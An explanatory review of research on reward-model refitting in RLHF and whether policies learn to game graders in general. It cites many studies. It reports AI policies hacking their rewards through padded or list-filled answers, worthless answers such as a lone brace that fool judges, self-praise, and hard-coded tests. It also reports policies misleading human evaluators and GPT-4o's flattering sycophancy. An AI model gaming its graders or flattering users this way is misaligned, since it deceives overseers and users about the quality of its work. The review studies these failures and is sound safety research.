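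Averaging reward models helped with these. In a summarisation task, the best of several summaries, chosen with a single reward model, beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a larger reward model scored both. Choosing with the average of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, raised this to 90%.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that the ensembles did not prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly 50% of the answers, both for the policy trained against the ensemble and for those trained against three of its five members. In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers.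 They attribute these exploits to optimisation moving the policy far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

An error that an ensemble shares may still disappear at the next refit. The five members were trained on the same comparisons, in which lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so the reward models' preference for lists probably came from gaps in the data rather than from the labellers' preferences. Fresh comparisons of the policy's list-filled answers could fill those gaps. In the formula, such an error belongs in $b$ for graders used side by side, but it may belong in $e_k$ for graders used one after another. The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found are good evidence that reward models share errors, but weaker evidence that those errors persist after refitting.

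### Newer evidence from panels of judges

More varied judges do not necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but fell with longer training, while the average verdict kept improving. The judges may share an error, but the average can also rise because the policy has found a flaw in one of them. The policy was itself one of the four judges, which makes the cause harder to identify.

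Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much a panel helps. If $J$ judges each have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, this falls towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it falls only to $\rho\sigma^2$, and a policy that searches through enough answers can still find ones that the whole panel overrates. In one of their audits, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

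The figure of 1.5 may be too low. In this audit, Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge's estimate of true quality, and they prove that independent noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. In a separate test on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly, a panel of five overrated its chosen answers less than single judges overrated theirs, and it chose correct answers slightly more often. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this was a narrow test.

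Their most useful result for refitting is that no analysis of the scores alone can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If the true quality rises by any amount and the shared error falls by the same amount, every judge's score stays the same. The same algebra applies to successive graders. Developers can compare an old reward model with a new one to find errors that differ between them, but if the two agree about an answer, both may be wrong. To detect a shared error, developers need an outside check, such as a program that verifies the answer.

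### Errors that come from the labellers

Errors that the labellers themselves make are the most likely to survive refits. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained against an imperfect grader would also fool people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

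For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests.

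Training raised the rate at which people approved the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People's mistakes increased in all three settings:

| Setting | Error rate before training | Error rate after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
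| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setting, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they had not put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

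If developers had refit the reward model on these people's verdicts, most of the wrong reading answers would have been labeled correct, and the new grader would have had the same error as the old one.

The programming result comes closest to general gaming. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator had written, usually three to five, although the policy had never seen those tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing than on reading the code. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that people tend to write easy tests, and code that handles easy inputs will pass them whoever the tester is. In that case, the policy would be using a fixed strategy that exploits an error testers share.

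Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage during training. When they used a language model to check these shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. In their rerun, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

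They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, allowing step-by-step reasoning, and giving both the policy and the grader the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Reward still did not rise while accuracy fell, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study, and they looked less closely at the programming task, where they found that about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

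Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people who judge long texts in a hurry often lack information too. That is true of some labelling, but given the criticism, the percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment works better as an illustration of a shared error. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not have given the reward model the passage. Giving the policy and the grader the full text made a large difference to accuracy, but a routine refit would not include that step because it doesn't change the labelling method.

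Current reward models show errors of both kinds. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the correct answers. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

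All five models, however, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. These are separate products, not successive refits of one model. Three of them also share a training method, which makes the agreement less striking than it would be among unrelated models. Still, a policy that moved from the oldest grader to the newest could keep its reward while still sounding confident, though it would have to change the length of its answers.

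A shared error can be corrected once someone has found it. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against uncertainty without collecting new preference labels. They identified a direction in the reward model's activations that corresponded to hedging and removed it. The same method worked on length bias, but it worked much less well on the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. That tendency is close to the flattery that Cotra expected to work on nearly every evaluator.

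## What happened in experiments that refitted the reward model several times?

Shared errors survive refitting by definition, so this section starts with an experiment that has none. Wolf and colleagues fitted a reward model and then refitted it three times, using a gold model as the labeller. They wanted to know whether refitting cures overoptimisation, postpones it, or leads it to keep recurring in new forms.

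Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it to imitate good answers to everyday instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for everything that followed. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better one. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, on those choices, then optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

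The experiments used a very low KL penalty, with $\lambda = 0.0001$. A policy with a KL divergence of 200 from its starting point would lose only 0.02 points of reward, so the penalty did little to prevent overoptimisation. The experiments ran for four rounds, nearly always with eight random seeds, and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

Anyone who refits has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared several answers:

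| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only; average score of all; lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; the average and lowest scores improved most at 160 million |
| Policy | Restart from the supervised model; continue the latest policy; start from a blend | Restarting was the most robust |

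### The reward model improved with each round

When Wolf and colleagues pooled the data and restarted the policy, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores in every round. The policy also reached a higher gold score at the same distance from its starting point. The gains shrank over successive rounds, and most methods improved little after the third. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, regardless of what they carried over from one round to the next.

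Refitting made the most difference to policies that had moved far from the supervised model. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell sharply and became negative. With restarts, the fourth-round policies' gold scores stayed positive at the same distance, however the researchers combined the data. A divergence of 200 is large for answers of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It means the policy was typically choosing tokens to which it gave at least twice the probability that the supervised model did.

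Pooling gives the reward model more data to learn from, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But the reward model that used only the latest round's data also did much better than the first one, even though it had no more comparisons. So it matters which answers the labeller compares, as well as how many.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones optimisation pushes the policy towards. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of reward-model scores with the distribution of gold scores. The two grew more alike as the policy approached the kind of answers in the reward model's training data, then diverged as it moved further away. This happened in every round, though fastest in the first. Even the last reward model therefore seems to have had flaws that the policy could still find, as the argument for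 general gaming assumes. However, comparing distributions ignores which answer received which score, so the result would be the same if a reward model swapped the scores of a good answer and a bad one.

Refitting would be finished if the reward model came out unchanged after developers optimised a policy against it, labelled the new outputs and trained it again. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges steadily to such a model. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence here. A reward model that had stopped changing could also still contain a shared error.

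### Restarting or continuing the policy

The best results came from runs that restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. Runs that carried the policy forward from round to round did worse, and only those runs exposed the same policy to a succession of graders.

Wolf and colleagues compared restarting policies with continuing to train them, using the same kind of reward model for both, trained on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds. The restarted policies improved every time. The continued policies overoptimised in the first and second rounds and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

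Blending, in which the researchers started each round from a mixture of the policy's weights from before and after the previous round, did better than continuing. The average gold score rose steadily but stayed below the score from restarting, and seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The larger reward model improved blending's results considerably, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds blending might match or overtake restarting.

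This result counts against Gao and colleagues' calculation that a single policy gains from every refit. But they divided a fixed distance into ever shorter stretches, whereas each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds lasted long enough for the policy to overoptimise. Developers who stop each round early might get results closer to the calculation, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who does not restart.

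### Why failing to recover is not yet general gaming

If a continued policy has a poor gold score after four graders, its scores from the new reward models help show whether it has learned to game graders in general. A policy that had learned this would get high scores from each new reward model. One that was merely stuck would keep producing the old exploit after the refit had stopped rewarding it, so it would score poorly on both the new reward model and the gold measure.

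Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. Entropy measures how varied a policy's answers are, and long optimisation reduces it. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the answers a policy produces, so it has little to compare when the policy writes nearly the same thing every time.

A formula from Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, helps to show how this blocks recovery. They consider an idealised form of training in which each update raises the probability of high-scoring answers while a KL penalty keeps the policy near its previous version. After $T$ updates with a constant step size $\eta$, the result is

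$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r_t$ is whichever grader is in use at update $t$. The probability of an answer therefore depends on its total score from all the graders so far.

In the previous section's example with four graders, the first exploit scores 2 points more than the honest answer at every update under grader 1 and 3 points less under grader 2. The exploit has therefore lost its entire advantage once grader 2 has been used for two-thirds as many updates as grader 1. If all four graders are used for the same number of updates, the answer that exploits their shared error ends up ahead, because it has the highest mean score of any fixed answer.

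The idealised update changes the probability of every possible answer, but real training uses only the answers that the policy samples. Suppose the first stage ended with the exploit a million times as likely as the honest answer. The idealised update would reverse this on schedule, but a real policy would almost never write the honest answer, so the new reward model would almost never have a chance to reward it. The next refit would probably suffer too, because the labeller compares pairs of the policy's own answers, and comparing two nearly identical answers provides little information.

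So a loss of variety can explain the failure even if the policy has no skill at exploiting graders, though it does not rule out such skill. Wolf and colleagues did not measure whether exploits came faster or were more general in later rounds.

General gaming was unlikely to appear in this experiment. The policy saw only the instruction, with no description of its grader, and a model of this size is unlikely to work out much about how its answers are scored. It also had no labelling mistakes to exploit. The experiment does support the view that refitting repairs the policy when the labels are sound. The gold score improved on instructions outside the training set, and a policy that cannot tell when it is being graded cannot limit its good behaviour to those times.

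### Updating the grader at every step

Developers can correct a grader during a round instead of waiting until it ends. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model throughout training on mathematics problems. The reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy. The reward model then learns from a pair of solutions. A simple program that compares final answers picks out a correct solution, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The program misses more than a third of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct.

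Hong and colleagues compared this method with a fixed reward model and with using the program alone as the grader. They measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reward model | Program alone | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.9% | 38.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.2% | 42.7% |

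With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly the maximum around step 120, and its accuracy on one of the problem sets began to collapse at the same time. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around half the maximum and accuracy kept rising.

Hong and colleagues never restarted the policy, yet it did not get stuck as Wolf and colleagues' continued policies did. One likely reason is that frequent corrections kept any exploit from dominating the policy's answers, and a policy that still writes varied answers can respond to a correction. The reference answers and the checking program must have helped too, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of more frequent updates.

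The program alone did almost as well as the updated reward model, so much of the benefit may come from having a reliable outside check, which many tasks lack. Hong and colleagues list the dependence on such a check as a limitation.

Hong and colleagues' updates also differ from an ordinary refit because the wrong solutions used to train the reward model are edited versions of correct ones, not the policy's own exploits. They report no exploits that returned after an update, but they did not catalogue the exploits, so an old one could have come back for a while without appearing in the averages.

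### Rewriting rubrics during training

No program can check the answer to an open-ended writing prompt, so Li and colleagues used a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A judge model with 72 billion parameters checked each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the answer met.

At each step, the judge compared two answers to the same prompt: the policy's highest-scoring answer and a reference answer by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. If the policy seemed to have met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrote the criterion or added a prohibition. Any answer that broke a prohibition got no reward. If the judge found no trick, it looked for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and made the rubric more demanding on that point.

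One prompt was for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric's only criterion was that the answer be a script. The policy returned Python code. The judge then added a criterion that required a broadcast script instead of a programming script.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps and measured how often Gemini 3 Pro rated its answers above the reference answers. With fixed rubrics, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general rules against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With rubrics that changed during training, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to about 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300. Three random seeds gave almost identical results. The policy also kept improving against an opponent not used in training, so it had not simply learned to imitate GPT-4.1.

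The quality of the corrections depended on how well the judge could recognise an exploit. Two stronger models each agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions when it had the reference answer, but with only 65% when it did not. In a version of the method that only repaired exploits, removing the references cut the policy's score on an instruction-following test from 82.9 to 77.4, below the 81.2 scored by a policy trained with fixed rubrics. Correcting the grader can therefore do more harm than leaving it alone if the developer misidentifies exploits.

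The policy trained on each prompt about three times in 300 steps, and a revised rubric took effect the next time its prompt came up. For most prompts, the policy therefore trained against only two revised rubrics. This shows that revision delays or prevents the decline seen with fixed rubrics, but it provides little evidence about what a policy would learn from dozens of revisions.

Li and colleagues sorted the exploits into more than 20 kinds but did not record when each one appeared. Some, like the Python script, depend on a single loosely worded criterion. Others could work on many graders. For example, some answers ended with self-praise, such as "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills". If these broader exploits had become more common during training, that would have been a sign that the policy was learning to game graders in general.

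Other researchers revise rubrics in similar ways. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a model for research tasks whose developers kept adding rules against new exploits as they detected them in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that doesn't look for exploits but removes a random subset of the criteria at every step, so the policy rarely faces the same rubric twice. A policy that cannot tell which criteria remain is limited to a fixed strategy, but an answer that meets every criterion through tricks still gets full marks whichever ones the method removes.

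Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that policies and graders that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this under demanding conditions, because both gave the grader outside help. In one study a program checked the answers, and in the other a stronger model supplied references. The danger should be greatest when the grader is retrained only on its own verdicts or on data from models that make the same mistakes.

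### Finding exploits before the policy does

Another approach is to train an attacker to find a reward model's flaws, then fix those flaws before training the real policy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded their attacker for answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as the rejected answers in new comparisons, retrained the first reward model from scratch, and attacked it again.

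Before any repairs, the attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks as successful, depending on the model. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that overoptimisation began later.

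If general gaming were easy to learn, exploits found on one reward model might also work on others. Bukharin and colleagues found only weak transfer from one of the three models and none between the other two. But their attack favoured exploits that do not transfer, because it rewarded the attacker for finding answers that a second reward model disliked. The researchers acknowledge that the method therefore misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

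The attacks eventually stopped succeeding, but this is also limited evidence. As Bukharin and colleagues describe the method, the attacker starts each round from an ordinary instruction-following model, so it does not build up experience across graders. Keeping the attacker's weights from round to round would better test whether such experience helps.

Other work supports the practical benefit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a judge model tended to prefer their answers. Hardening the reward models further did not significantly strengthen that preference. A single retraining can also leave much of the gaming in place. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) retrained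 a reward model once on an attacker's exploits, and the rate of gaming on coding tasks fell from 57% to 32% for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

### How a changed reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic

These experiments had a reasonably reliable way to tell whether a new grader was better than the old one, which developers of commercial chatbots may lack. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

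According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company found that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. An earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

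A small calculation shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose flattery costs an answer 2 points under the main reward and gains it 3 points from users. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, flattery loses half a point overall. If each has 50%, it gains half a point. The main reward still penalises flattery as much as before, but training now encourages it. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

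OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. However, OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. An error in that feedback would make the model look better in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

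The GPT-4o episode supports the premise that a new grader can introduce a new flaw. OpenAI changed the mix of rewards for reasons other than correcting a known exploit, so this was not strictly a refit. The episode also does not show that GPT-4o tracked its grader, because a model that flatters out of fixed habit can still win approval from most users.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. Returning to an earlier model avoids the difficulty Wolf and colleagues found with continued policies. The episode therefore provides no evidence about what GPT-4o would have learned if OpenAI had kept the updated model and trained the flattery out of it.

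## Can training find a policy that adapts to graders it cannot see?

In ordinary RLHF, the prompt doesn't indicate which reward model will score the policy's answer. A question about South African politics is worded the same before and after a refit. The score is computed only once the answer is complete, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights without including it in the policy's input. So a policy that padded its answers for the old reward model cannot detect, while writing, that padding no longer raises its score.

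There are three ways a policy could exploit a grader it cannot see. The context may contain clues about the grader. A single strategy may work on most graders, so the policy needs no clues. Or training may leave the policy with weights that let it learn each new exploit faster, so it adapts early in each round without recognising its grader.

### Policies that can see their past rewards

Adapting is much easier for a policy that can see its rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on long series of related tasks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used much the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both teams gave the network its previous action and its reward as inputs. This method is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

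Wang and colleagues' simplest tasks were bandit problems, in which the network chooses repeatedly between options that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. They trained a network on 20,000 two-option problems of 100 choices each, with new probabilities every time. They then froze its weights and gave it new problems. The network still learned which option was better within each problem, using only its internal state. It beat two standard algorithms and came fairly close to the best possible method. When they removed only the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

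Duan and colleagues explain that when different tasks call for different strategies, such a network learns to adapt because it has to estimate from the rewards which task it is in and act on that estimate. On problems with 10 options and 100 choices, their network earned 83.5 points on average, compared with 49.9 for choosing at random. On the hardest problems, with 50 options and 500 choices, it earned 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for the best method.

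The earlier example with four graders becomes a bandit problem if the policy can read its scores. Suppose it writes $N$ answers for the same unknown grader. It can try the three exploits in turn and keep using the first one that scores 8. If none does, the grader must be grader 4, and the policy can switch to the shared error. Averaged over the four graders, this search scores a total of $7.75N - 6.75$ points, while using the shared error from the start scores $7N$. Searching therefore scores higher once the policy writes more than nine answers for the same grader.

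A chatbot in ordinary RLHF is like the network without the reward input. The rewards change its weights, but it does not receive them as input, so it cannot use them to work out which grader is scoring it now.

### Clues in the context

Some training tasks reveal the grader. A coding agent can often open the test files, run the tests, see which ones failed and try again, which is close to reading its own reward. A writing task may include the rubric in the prompt. Bronson Schoen, who studies scheming at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that in agentic coding, models reason about a literal "grader" and search for one, and that they also reason about likely graders more generally.

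Even without such files, the type of task is a clue to the grader. A program probably checks numerical answers to mathematics problems, while a reward model or a person probably judges advice about a quarrel with a friend.

These clues help a policy tell a test suite from a reward model, but they are much less useful for telling the third version of a reward model from the fourth, because a refit changes the reward model but not the prompts. A policy could also hold beliefs about its graders in its weights, and Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking by instilling such beliefs. But a belief about the third version may be wrong about the fourth, and if the policy cannot see its scores, the belief stays wrong until training corrects it.

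### One strategy for many graders

A policy without clues has to rely on a fixed strategy, so it matters how many graders fall for the same trick. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this for language models that judge mathematics answers against a reference. They took 14 kinds of worthless answer from earlier research, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. They then counted how often each judge accepted such an answer as correct across 471 problems:

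| Judge | Accepts a lone brace | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

A policy that always answered with a brace would score well with three of these judges and earn almost nothing from two. The brace is a fairly general exploit, but a single change of judge can still make it fail, as the drop from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 shows. These judges are different models, though, and a developer who refits one reward model on a growing set of comparisons may see smaller changes.

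### What makes an exploit quick to learn

The remaining possibility is that the policy learns each new exploit faster. Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against these judges, and their results show what that speed depends on.

They used a method called GRPO, in which the policy writes several answers to each problem and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Training can strengthen an exploit only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied two rates that they could measure in advance, the policy's propensity to write the exploit and the judge's false-positive rate for it. They call the product the exposure. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards for an exploit at the start is

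$$256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

An exploit that makes up 2% of the answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote one of the 14 exploits in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. So the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every exploit had each share once. Training then ran for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward.

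To decide when exploitation began, the researchers had the policy answer each of 100 held-out problems twice, every ten steps. They measured the share of answers that used a given exploit, were wrong according to a hidden checking program, and still passed the judge. Onset was the first of two consecutive checks at which this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

In the main experiment, 12 of 36 runs reached this point. In all 12, the exploit that took off first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the highest propensity in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before onset. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for six new runs that started with two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They predicted the right exploit in all six runs, and onset always fell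 within the predicted range of steps.

The false-positive rate alone predicted well whether an exploit would take off. Given one exploit that took off and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time in the core runs, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure was more useful for predicting which of several flaws the policy would exploit first.

Difficulty mattered as well. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage, meaning the size of its push, of

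$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A policy that can already do the task gains less from fooling its grader. Judges that were easy to fool accepted about a fifth of the early answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. Training therefore reinforced a successful exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

In four runs, the closest thing to a refit, the researchers used a rule to reject one exploit and started again from the same policy. Two of these runs blocked the exploit that had originally taken over. A different exploit then took over, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. So when a policy can already use several exploits, blocking one may delay the exploitation only briefly.

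Exploits also replaced one another when the judge stayed the same. In three of the runs with two exploits, the second began to spread quickly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, so it could still spread once the first filled most of the policy's answers. But in a fourth run, the exploit the judge accepted more often had disappeared from the policy's output by that point and never took over. Wolf and colleagues blamed the same kind of loss of variety for their continued policies' failure to recover.

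Policies trained without the added exploits showed almost no exploitation. One trained for the full 300 steps against a judge with large flaws, but it wrote only five exploit answers in 76,800 attempts, and exploitation never began. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result for coding models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team varied the training in many ways, including letting the model try again after feedback, but the models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

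These failures are probably better evidence about small models than about current large ones. According to Redwood Research, current AI systems routinely hard-code test cases or train on the test set to score well. A capable model may find an exploit by reasoning that a small one would find only by chance, so its past output could be a poor guide to what it will try. Lyu and colleagues also looked for only 14 known patterns, and they note that larger policies may find others.

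The results suggest how repeated refitting could make a policy better at gaming graders in general without the policy recognising the grader. If each grader leaves the policy with a few more exploits that it still uses occasionally, one of them is more likely to match a flaw in the next grader. But long optimisation can also reduce the variety of exploits the policy uses, which would slow its learning under a new grader. Ordinary training does not reward a policy for how fast it will learn under a later grader, so any speed-up would be a by-product. Measuring a speed-up would require moving a trained policy from one judge to the next, which Lyu and colleagues did not do.

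### A toy model of reward-seeking

A policy could also learn exploits faster because it has learned to reason about what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, an online essay from 2026, gives a simple mathematical model of when such reasoning should spread during training. It extends the behavioral selection model, in which training favours whatever patterns of thought cause a high reward.

The model sorts answers into two groups, those that follow reasoning about reward and those that do not. The policy's expected reward on a task is

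$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $s$ is the average reward with it, and $l$ is the average reward without it. The essay calls $l$ the "local skill" because it comes from habits that work on a particular task. If $p$ is 1%, $s$ is 0.8 and $l$ is 0.5, then the policy's average reward $J$ is 0.503, only 0.003 higher than it would be without any reward-seeking reasoning.

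An equation from another toy model helps to show how $p$ grows. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, the push towards an option equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For reward-seeking, that gives

$$p\,(s - J) = p\,(1-p)\,(s-l)$$

With a gap of 0.3 between $s$ and $l$, the push is about 250 times stronger at $p$ = 50% than at $p$ = 0.1%. A rare pattern therefore grows very slowly at first, however useful it is.

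Meanwhile, the policy is getting better at the task in the ordinary way. While $p$ is small, nearly all its practice raises the local skill $l$. If $l$ catches up with $s$ before $p$ has grown much, reward-seeking stops spreading. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts well ahead and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without a head start if the policy gets better at it fast enough.

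Training on many tasks helps a policy learn reward-seeking faster relative to local skills, which are specific to one task, if reward-seeking transfers better between tasks. A policy that learns to work out what the grader rewards on one coding task may do the same on another, while knowing the quirks of one code library helps little with the next. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, and training on each one also pushes the policy towards reward-seeking on every other task, with a fraction $c$ of the strength. The total push towards reward-seeking on each task is then $k = 1 + (N-1)c$ times as strong as it would be from training on that task alone. With $c = 0.1$ and a hundred tasks, it is about 11 times as strong. If local skills do not transfer at all, they improve no faster than they would with a single task.

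The essay defines "critical diversity" as the smallest number of training environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. In its simulations, with up to 10,000 environments, critical diversity rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

A rough calculation shows where a line like this could come from. While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate of about $k\,p^2(s-l)$, in suitable units of time. Starting from $p_0$ and holding the gap constant, it takes a time of about $1/(k\,p_0(s-l))$ to become large. If the local skill needs time $T$ to close the gap, reward-seeking wins only if

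$$k\,p_0\,(s-l)\,T > 1$$

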